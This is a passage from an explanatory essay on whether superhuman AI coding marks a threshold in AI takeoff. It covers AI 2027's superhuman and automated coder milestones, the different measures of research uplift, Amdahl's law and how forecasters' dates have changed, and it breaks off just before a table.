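# Superhuman coding in AI takeoff arguments: threshold or continuum

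## How AI research is done and what a threshold would mean

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months and a slow one years or more. The classic definition runs from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, but Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both terms so vague that it is better to measure takeoff by its effects on the outside world, such as how many years' worth of ordinary progress in batteries, robotics or materials would happen in one calendar year.

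Many arguments for a fast takeoff rely on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and that research produces better AI. Coding matters in these arguments because it is the part of the research where AI already helps most. Some forecasters treat the superhuman coder, an AI that does all the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than people, as an important threshold. Others expect AI to speed up research gradually, with no point that matters much more than the points around it. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of the other work in an AI laboratory.

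### One round of research

A round of AI research starts with an idea, such as a change to the structure of the neural network or a new way of producing training data. Someone writes the code for it. The team then trains a small model with the change, compares it with a model without the change, argues about what the difference means, and decides what to try next.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the scenario AI 2027, sort this work into two kinds. Experiment selection means having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results. Experiment implementation means writing the code, running it and watching it run. Selection takes people's time, and so does the coding. The run itself takes computing power and a good deal of waiting. (AI agents blur the line a little, since an agent that writes code also needs chips to run on.)

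In their picture of a typical month, most of the company's computing power goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at miniature scale move on to the small runs, the best of those move on to larger tests, and a few end up in the big run. The machines are rarely idle, because while one team writes code or studies its results, another team's experiment is running. So if a team could suddenly write its code almost instantly, it would find the machines already in use.

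### Computing power, software and effective compute

AI laboratories use computing power, or compute, in two ways. Training compute goes into the main run that produces the next model, and more of it improves the model directly, without any new ideas. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas. It improves models indirectly through software progress, which means getting more capability from the same compute with better algorithms, data and training methods.

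Effective compute measures gains from more compute and from better algorithms on one scale. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines growth in effective compute between two models as how many times more compute the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer, better one. The developers are assumed to use the algorithms of their own day, with about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. "Match" is hard to define because no single test fairly compares models that are far apart in ability, so METR fell back on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge each model's economic value.

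*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training compute in notable frontier runs has grown about 4.5x a year since 2010, and that better training algorithms add a gain of about 3x a year. Together, these increase effective compute by over 10x a year. Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, add perhaps another 3x.

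### Four meanings of "2x"

When a company reports that AI has made its research twice as fast, the claim can mean at least four very different things.

Coding uplift is how many times faster programming work gets done because of AI. Labour uplift is the same ratio for all of a researcher's own work, including thinking and meetings. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, connects the two with an example from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the new code is as good as the old, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula from economics, gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The exponent is coding's share of the working time before AI.

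Labour uplift is smaller because the other half of the work goes no faster. A researcher who kept the same mix of code and other work could at most double their output, even if the code appeared instantly. The formula allows somewhat more because people use more code when it is easier to produce, adding extra checks or extra variants of an experiment.

Labour uplift is also easy to measure wrongly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it as the X at which the company would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but staff who worked X times faster at everything. Asking staff how much longer this week's tasks would have taken by hand tends to produce bigger numbers, because some of those tasks would not have been done without AI. Kwa reports that people at METR now generate things like a diagram of all the dependencies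 between a project's tasks, which might take many times longer by hand but which nobody would have made that way. Redwood Research also distinguishes faster staff from extra staff, and considers a company with X times as many people much less productive than one with the same people working X times as fast.

The software progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress goes with AI help than without it. As Kokotajlo and Lifland explain it, a multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without. If researchers became X times faster and also got X times the experiment compute, progress would go X times faster. If only the researchers speed up, they have to run their experiments on the same amount of compute, so progress speeds up by less. Redwood Research guesses that progress is proportional to labour uplift to the power 0.55 times experiment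 compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, Kwa's labour uplift of 2.83 then gives a multiplier of only 1.77. Redwood Research also finds labour exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a labour uplift of 4 could mean a multiplier anywhere between 1.5 and 2.6.

Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at an earlier rate, whatever the cause. In METR's survey, a threefold overall acceleration meant that a year of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take four months. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which need more chips, and faster software research does not make chips arrive sooner. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to software and one third to training compute. With those shares, Kwa's 1.77 becomes an overall acceleration of 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5. On these assumptions,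 an eightfold rise in code makes capabilities improve about 1.5 times as fast.

Software's share of AI progress is disputed. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of progress to training compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth figures can be compared on a logarithmic scale, which is the right one for factors that multiply. On that scale, software accounts for 42% of yearly growth without the gains made after the main training run and 59% with them, so the figures are compatible with either side of the dispute.

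With Kwa's and Redwood Research's constants, a "2x" on each measure corresponds to these values on the others:

| What "2x" refers to | Coding uplift | Labour uplift | Software progress multiplier | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Labour uplift | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Software progress multiplier | 12 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Overall acceleration | 28 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

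The table assumes that AI helps only with code and that AI is the only cause of the change, but either assumption could be false. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's labour uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. An AI that was poor at coding but chose much better experiments could speed up software progress without any coding uplift. A company that bought chips faster than before would see overall acceleration even without help from AI.

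Several estimates seem to contradict each other only because they measure different things. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress, and in July Kwa concluded that labour uplift there was probably over 2x. Both can be right, since Kwa estimated that Anthropic would reach that doubling at a labour uplift of about 3.5x. Redwood Research puts the figure at about 5.3x. The two figures differ because Kwa's calculation covers only software progress and leaves out training compute.

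METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, a doubling that belongs in the bottom row. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the estimate's range as about 1.3x to 3x. METR thinks AI probably caused most, though not all, of the speed-up.

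### The dispute before 2025

The argument that AI could drive its own improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This premise is stronger than superhuman coding, which only requires a machine to be better than people at one part of AI research.

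In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) replaces Good's certainty with a quantitative question: if an AI invests its thinking in making AI better, how much additional thinking does it get back? He sets out three possible answers. Improvements may get exponentially harder, so that each reinvestment returns less than the last and the process dies out. The returns may be about what the world economy already gets from reinvesting its discoveries, in which case growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Or the returns may be far larger. Yudkowsky defends this last view, partly because large gains in ability during human evolution did not take exponentially longer stretches of selection, and partly because an AI could rewrite its own software, whereas people have never been able to redesign their own brains.

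In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for the gradual side. He argued that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That weaker system would already transform the world, and the strong one would arrive in an economy that was growing very fast. Slow takeoff in this sense means larger effects sooner. Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous while working through the essay in 2021.

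Christiano also offered a test, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expected this, but still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Even in a "slow" takeoff, growth would speed up enormously, from a doubling in four years to a doubling in one. Christiano's argument is against a sudden arrival. Applied to coding, it implies that AI which does most of the programming comes before AI which does all of it, and that much of the benefit also comes early. It leaves open whether progress that builds up gradually could at some point start to sustain itself.

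### What a threshold can be

People who disagree about whether coding is a threshold often mean different things by the word.

A threshold can mean a line drawn for convenience on a smooth scale, like the legal age of majority. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, and calls that figure "pretty arbitrary". A line like this is useful for forecasts and rules, but nothing in particular happens when a company crosses it, and moving it changes the forecast date without changing what anyone expects of the world. Cotra warns that when powerful AI seems only a few years off, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

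A threshold can also be a jump in ability, where AI goes from poor to excellent at something with little in between. Christiano's argument addresses this kind of threshold. In coding, a jump would be a gap in ability between one generation of models and the next that was unexpected given earlier progress.

A change in the growth rate differs from a jump, because ability can still pass through every intermediate level, only faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found such a speed-up on three measures of AI capability. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the finding may not carry over to other work. It can take a lot of data to tell a jump from a change of rate. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with the model Mythos being a single step up, with the same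 pace of progress before and after it. That explanation no longer fits when the scores of the company's unreleased models are included.

The remaining meaning of "threshold" is a tipping point beyond which a feedback loop sustains itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, but stresses that he is not arguing that AI must behave like uranium. Whether the reaction sustained itself depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. At a k of 0.9, one neutron leads to a total of 10, counting itself, and at 0.99 it leads to 100. While k was below 1, the neutron count rose and then levelled off each time the team pulled a control rod out a little. At a k of 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

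Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass this point between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, though there was nothing special about the bricks in layer 57. A system can pass a tipping point without a jump in any of its parts. A very large effect doesn't prove that it has passed one, because a feedback loop just below the tipping point already multiplies its input many times over. For AI research, the corresponding question is whether progress would keep getting faster through software alone, with computing power held fixed. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

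AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by the group behind AI 2027, shows how several of these meanings can fit in one model. The same formulas apply at every stage, so there is no built-in jump when AI takes over the coding. The milestones mark where different parts of the formulas start to dominate. After coding is automated, further gains in coding help less and less because compute for experiments runs short. The pace then depends more on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. In some of the simulations, AI takes over all the coding and later the rest of the research, but the feedback loop still dies down until more compute arrives.

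## The superhuman coder and the automated coder, as defined

AI 2027 and the later AI Futures Model each define a stage at which AI has taken over coding. AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC) has to outdo a company's programmers hundreds of times over, whereas the AI Futures Model's automated coder (AC), the group's headline milestone since December 2025, only has to match them.

### The superhuman coder

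Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder (SC) by what a leading AI company could do with it. Using 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent would finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's top coder. These tasks don't include choosing which experiments to run. The agents would also need a wide enough range of expertise to be 30 times faster than top coders with other specialities.

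The speed requirement applies to the total time a task takes, not to how fast the AI writes or thinks. An agent that wrote code at ten times human pace could qualify if it avoided most false starts.

For a company with 200 researchers, this means 6,000 agents. If the work could be divided perfectly among them, they would do as much work as 180,000 top coders. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the definition compares the AIs with a human workforce that has 30 copies of every person, each working 30 times faster. The host, Daniel Filan, had first misread it as saying that 30 times as many AIs, running 30 times faster, would together equal the existing staff, which would be a low bar.

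An SC must meet requirements for cost and speed as well as skill, and *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the companion paper that predicts when an SC will arrive, treats cost and speed separately. It starts from an AI that can already do an AI company's real coding projects at human cost and speed, and estimates how much longer it would take to get 30 times as many agents working 30 times faster. Lifland's median was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6, while forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated 13.5, all assuming the 2024 rate of AI progress. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to four years. So an AI could match the best programmers in skill for half a year or more before it qualified as an SC.

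Whether an AI qualifies as an SC also depends on the company. If a company doubled its stock of chips, 5% of its compute would run twice as many agents, so an AI that had previously fallen short of the required number could become an SC without changing. Hiring more researchers would raise the number required. Lifland and Jurkovic count research engineers, while Kokotajlo and Lifland count researchers. If half the researchers are engineers, Lifland and Jurkovic's definition requires half as many agents.

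### The automated coder

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a more intuitive test for the AC milestone: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

For its model, AI Futures Project turns this into a comparison of output. An AI is an AC if, placed in the present day with 5% of the company's compute, it would be as productive alone as the human coders would be without any AI. Lifland told AXRP that the comparison leaves out the difficulty of removing AI from people's workflows. A real company would face that difficulty, so it might refuse to give up its AI even while the AI was less productive than its human coders. It might also keep those coders well after the AI had matched them, for instance to take responsibility for security.

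Programmers are still useful after the AC milestone. Suppose a job takes them 100 hours without AI. An AI can do 95 hours' worth of it almost instantly, but takes 20 times as long as a person on the remaining 5 hours' worth. Working alone, the AI also needs 100 hours, so it just qualifies as an AC. If people do the part that the AI is bad at, the whole job takes 5 hours, which is 20 times faster than either could do it alone. This is why forecasters expect a very high coding uplift by the time an AC exists.

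An AI can easily be an AC without being an SC. The AC definition has no separate requirement for speed or number of copies, so an AI that was slower than a person at each task could qualify by working on many tasks at once. An SC should nearly always be an AC as well, since it does far more on the same share of compute. The possible exception is due to the words "on average" in the 2025 definition. An AI could meet that average by being far more than 30 times faster at most coding tasks, yet be unable to do a few essential ones, so the company would still need its programmers. In December 2025 AI Futures Project restated the SC as an AI that matches the enlarged and accelerated workforce "autonomously", which rules out this exception.

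### Observing the crossing

The day a company reached either milestone would be very hard to identify, because no company is likely to fire its programmers or switch off its AI to find out. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked how anyone would know that an AC had arrived, and whether AI might speed up development 10 or 100 times while one unsolved weakness still ruled out layoffs. In the example of the 100-hour job, this would happen if the AI could not do the last 5 hours' worth of work at all, since the uplift would still be 20 but the AI could never finish the job alone.

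The SC's speed requirement looks easier to test, since a company could time its agents and its top coders on the same sample of tasks. But the sample would have to include projects that take people weeks or months, and the company would probably have a newer model by the time the people finished. Testing the AC requires people who work without AI, and few programmers now want to do that, even for a study.

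A related test at least specifies what "without AI" means. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* uses Cotra's notion of parity, the point at which a company would be better off firing all the humans in a field than going back to the AI of 2020. For AI research as a whole, it gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 26% chance of full automation, where firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%. Full automation is a much stricter standard, so the similar probabilities suggest that AI would move from parity to full automation fairly quickly. If so, the exact threshold matters little for a forecast, although it could matter a great deal to a company that had promised to act on reaching it.

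### The milestones above coding

In AI 2027, the SC is the lowest of four milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each of them a software progress multiplier, measured against a company that uses no AI from after 2024, and estimated when each would follow if an SC arrived in March 2027 and training compute stopped growing:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Software progress multiplier | Median date |
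|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and in many copies | 5 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The best human AI researcher's whole job, faster and in many copies | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | April 2028 |

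The superhuman coder's multiplier is only 5 because faster coding does little to speed up the rest of the research. The dates are much less certain than they look, with an 80% range for ASI that runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

"Vastly better" means that the SIAR exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's, the SIAR's would be worth 16 times the best researcher's. The definition of ASI applies a similar rule to every cognitive task, with the median professional in the whole field as the baseline.

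The milestones could arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR or very close to one, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. An SC cannot arrive after a SAR, because a SAR's work includes the coding.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project kept the names but loosened the definitions. The new SAR has to be an AC and, using 1% of the company's compute, match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher. It no longer needs 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. The SIAR's lead is now measured in standard deviations, so if the top researcher is three above the median, the SIAR is nine above it.

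The group also added a milestone for general ability, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means that, given three months and the resources of a large technology company, it could automate 95% of the US jobs that people can do remotely. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI compute. The model's ASI could do the same jobs far better than the best human. Because the definitions changed, a forecast for "SAR" or "ASI" made in 2025 refers to a slightly different event from one made in 2026.

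### Why the milestone changed

The authors have said little about why they replaced the SC with the AC. AI Futures Project notes that the AC has a weaker efficiency requirement, and Lifland told AXRP only that there were "various reasons". The change does suit the new model, though.

In 2025 the group used separate models for the periods before and after the superhuman coder (SC). It had to choose the SC's multiplier by judgement as an input, and the models then filled in the values between milestones, so the forecast depended on getting that multiplier right. The AI Futures Model instead calculates coding labour, research taste and the resulting progress at every level of capability. It uses the same formulas before and after the automated coder (AC), the level at which AI alone can do the programmers' work.

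Lifland and Jurkovic's code also filled in the multiplier's values between milestones incorrectly. They had meant the multiplier's excess over 1 to grow exponentially, since a multiplier of 1 means no help from AI, but the code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially. In their illustration, with a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the SC, the value halfway should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The mistake made the SC arrive about nine months too early in their model.

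This was a small part of the difference between the old model and the new one. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the SC in January 2027 if time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, grew ever faster. The new one put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI research assistance before the SC, partly because the old model left out the growing difficulty of finding software improvements. Revised estimates of the settings, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute account for about a year each.

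### The forecast dates

These are the forecasters' overall medians, after they adjusted their models' results for things the models leave out:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| Around the turn of 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

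AI 2027 has an SC arriving in March 2027, but none of the 2025 medians is 2027. Its authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years, and a forecast with a long tail of late dates can have a median later than its most likely year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the scenario's date with the later medians. Other forecasters expected later dates from the start. In April 2025, Jurkovic's overall median for the SC was 2028, while the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033.

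The first two rows are hard to compare because the milestone changed. An AC is easier to build than an SC, so Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to late 2029 was a bigger delay than it seems. For the same reason, his AC median of November 2027 does not show that he now expects faster progress than he did in April 2025.

The dates moved earlier in April 2026 partly because the latest models had done well on METR's tests and both forecasters now thought that time horizons were doubling faster. The dates also moved because Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of what the milestone requires. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

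By August the group was combining time horizons with AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, and giving uplift the most weight. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed for an SC had once been ten years, and Jurkovic's a month and a half. The update also clears up an ambiguity by stating that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

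The three forecasters agree more about early dates than late ones. Each gives at least a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027. Their 90th percentiles are April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts AI progress without using a coding milestone. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, without the full automation of coding that drives the AI Futures Model.

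### Extrapolating coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues also describe a forecast simple enough to do by hand. They subtract 1 from today's coding uplift to leave only the part that AI adds, then assume that this part keeps doubling at a steady pace until the uplift is high enough for an AC.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an AC at 20x. The part that AI adds therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. After t months the uplift is

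1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(t/5),

and it reaches 20 when 2^(t/5) = 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

All three inputs are partly guesses. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo weighed a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considered too low, against a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported about 4x. For the doubling time, he used surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The uplift above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Allowing for an unusually strong model at the end of that period lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo settled on 5 in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The 20x is reduced from the full model's 32x, which does not allow for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people.

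With the other inputs held fixed, setting the AC at 32x instead of 20x moves the date by less than four months, to September 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months alone brings it forward to November 2027. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers now affects the date most, and far more than the choice between 20x and 32x. Starting from an uplift of 4x gives September 2027, and starting from 1.04x gives spring 2030.

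Kokotajlo's overall median is half a year earlier than this simple result. In the full model, the doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the coding and accelerates research. He was encouraged that estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. But he chose the settings for all three, and the authors concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views.

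A reader of the August update objected to the 20x figure on the grounds that no speed-up of human programmers proves that AI could work without them. In the full model, AI Futures Project gets around this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually takes over even the last of them. The group finds it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever. If people did stay better at a few such tasks for a long time, uplift could pass 20x, or even 32x, years before any company could do without its programmers.

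## From faster coding to faster research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if AI made the coding in AI research about 100 times faster, software progress would go 5 times faster. Amdahl's law, the usual formula, gives a speedup of only about 2 times if coding takes half of the working time. The two figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about what a company does once coding takes almost no time. Similar assumptions determine how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, and so how much the superhuman coder (SC) would change when it arrived.

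### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The same reasoning applies to any job whose steps follow one another. If one step takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. The bottom of the fraction is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. It consists of 1 − s for the work that takes as long as before and s/k for the faster step.

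Suppose coding takes half of research time and AI makes it 30 times faster. A project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/30, or 0.517, of its former time, so research goes about 1.9 times faster. Coding 5 times faster would already speed up research 1.67 times, while coding 100 times faster would speed it up 1.98 times, and instant coding 2 times. If research worked like this, the superhuman coder would hardly be a threshold, because companies would have had most of the benefit long before it arrived.

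The overall speed-up depends heavily on how much of the research time goes to coding. With the same 30-fold speed-up in coding, research would go 1.4 times faster if coding took 30% of the time and 3.1 times faster if it took 70%. In some sciences, the share that AI can speed up is small. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists what delays biomedical research: legal agreements between universities, approvals to use protected genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review. Each can take months, and AI shortens almost none of them. Commercial software also has slow steps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a review of an economics paper on AI coding tools, uses Amdahl's law to explain why large gains in writing code lead to smaller gains in finished products.

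Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, one step after another. Neither assumption quite fits an AI laboratory. When code is easier to produce, different experiments become worth running, so the law can underestimate the overall speedup. It can also overestimate it, because several teams share chips that are already busy. If every team worked twice as fast in the same way as before, the company would need twice as much experiment compute.

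### From 100x to 5x in AI 2027

By definition, an SC finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this to about 100 because there would also be many more copies of the SC than human coders, and each copy would be as good as the best human, not the average one. They agree that research as a whole would speed up far less, since people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They get to 5x by multiplying five guesses:

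| Effect | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| All five multiplied | 1.9 to 18 | 5.8 |

The midpoints are geometric means, which suit factors that multiply.

Flexible prioritisation means giving most of the compute to the best project. Suppose five teams have 20% each. If the best team got all of it today, its project might go only 1.5 times faster, because the team couldn't write code fast enough to make good use of the extra compute. With almost instant code, the project could go about 5 times faster. Whether that helps the company depends on how much more valuable the best project is than the others. If all five were equally valuable, running one at five times the speed would gain nothing.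 If the best was worth twice the average, the company would progress twice as fast. The range of 1.5 to 3 is therefore roughly a guess about how much more the top project is worth than the average one. Companies don't concentrate their compute like this now because, at 1.5 times the speed, the top project would have to be worth more than 3.3 times the average for the company to benefit.

Teams would also look for ways to run smaller experiments, and the company could move towards research that needs a lot of code but little compute, such as building complicated scaffolds, the software around a model that helps it use tools and carry out long tasks. Agents could reduce waste by checking every experiment for bugs before it started, watching it run and stopping it once the answer was clear. In 2025, companies often left even medium-sized experiments running overnight with nobody watching. Experiments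 could also test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations. One drawback is that copies of the same AI may share blind spots that a colleague with a different background would notice.

Under Amdahl's law, making coding 100 times faster makes research 5 times faster only if coding takes about 81% of research time. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't claim that coding takes that much, and in one of their examples they put all of experiment implementation at 50%. Their argument depends on researchers reorganising their work. All four gains in the table come from using abundant code to learn more from the same chips.

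This makes the argument plausible, but the numbers are weak. Multiplying the factors assumes that each gain stays just as large after the company has made the others. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, much narrower than the 1.9 to 18 in the table, because it treats their guesses as independent, and independent guesses are unlikely to all be too high or all too low. But guesses by the same two people may well err in the same direction.

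The method also seems to give estimates that are too high. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended it to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), they got a multiplier of 417, while two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24. They dismissed the 417 as too high and used 25. One of those surveys asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Asked directly, they expected AI progress to speed up about fivefold on average, but their estimates of the separate effects multiplied to about 14. If the breakdown for the SC was too high by the same ratio, the true figure would be about 2, close to the answer from Amdahl's law. The survey is limited evidence because it had only five respondents and asked a different question, but it is a reason to distrust estimates made by multiplying many guesses.

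The estimate also omits effects that would raise it. An SC would probably help a little with choosing experiments. It could also build better training environments, which would improve models without any new scientific insight. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their 5x "just a guess". For the same quantity, the companion paper on timelines uses a median of 8.5 from Lifland (80% range 2.5 to 40) and 5.5 from Jurkovic (80% range 2 to 20). Lifland later told AXRP that in the group's newer model even unlimited coding labour gives only about 15x, because experiment compute runs short.

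### The activities that AI leaves alone

Steve Newman objects more broadly in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that AI research involves much more than designing, coding and interpreting experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test models for safety and try them out informally. More complex models will probably require new activities as well. Some of this work will be harder for AI than the rest, and the slow activities will hold back the others.

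Newman mainly disputes the multipliers of 25 to 2,000 that AI 2027 gives to the milestones above the SC. For research to go 25 times faster under Amdahl's law, the activities that AI doesn't speed up can take at most 4% of the original time, or about two weeks of a working year. For research to go 2,000 times faster, they can take at most an hour a year, even if everything else is instant.

AI 2027 had already replied to this kind of objection with a hypothetical AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to rule out a speed-up of more than 2x. But if the AI picks much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, and progress can more than double. The reply is right that the law only covers the time needed for a fixed piece of work. But it gives little support for a large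 speed-up from an SC, whose main strength is in carrying out experiments. Newman adds that good judgement about experiments will probably come late, and that progress depends on many different activities, not just two.

The discussion under the essay partly resolved the dispute. A SAR has to do a researcher's whole job as well as the best human, including the parts that are hardest for AI, so no human step is left to slow it down. Newman agreed that the objection came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones. A commenter gave pure mathematics as an example of research without slow human steps. With a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, mathematics would presumably advance more than 1,000 times faster. AI research also needs experiments, so compute would still limit it.

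Only the part of Newman's objection about timing survives. If a milestone requires AI to master the hardest activity, it arrives only when AI has done so. Newman's example is output whose quality is a matter of taste. A company that can't tell good output from bad can't quickly train models to improve it, however fast it writes code.

### Automating part of the work

Forecasters disagree most about the period before AI can do everything, when people and AI share the work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, says that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

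Amdahl's law becomes very simple if AI makes a share a of the work almost free and people can't skip the rest. Research labour then goes

1 / (1 − a)

times faster. At 50% automation this gives 2x, at 80% it gives 5x, at 95% it gives 20x and at 99% it gives 100x. Automating one more percentage point has very different effects along the way. Going from 50% to 51% raises the speed from 2 to 2.04, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 50 to 100. In the first case AI takes over a fiftieth of the work people still do, and in the second it takes over half.

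Suppose AI does half of the work today and takes over another tenth of the original total each year. The speed-up is 2x now, then 2.5x, 3.3x, 5x and 10x over the next four years. In the fifth year AI takes over the last tenth, and people no longer limit the speed. Research speed would rise gradually at first and then suddenly take off, even though the automated share grew by the same amount every year.

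But the last tasks are probably the hardest, so the automated share may not rise so steadily. In the simplified timelines model that Kwa built for METR, the share follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens as it approaches 100% and never gets there. AI Futures Project's S-shaped curve for coding has a ceiling of 105%, a number that METR considers somewhat arbitrary. Under the 1/(1 − a) formula, the two ceilings give these results:

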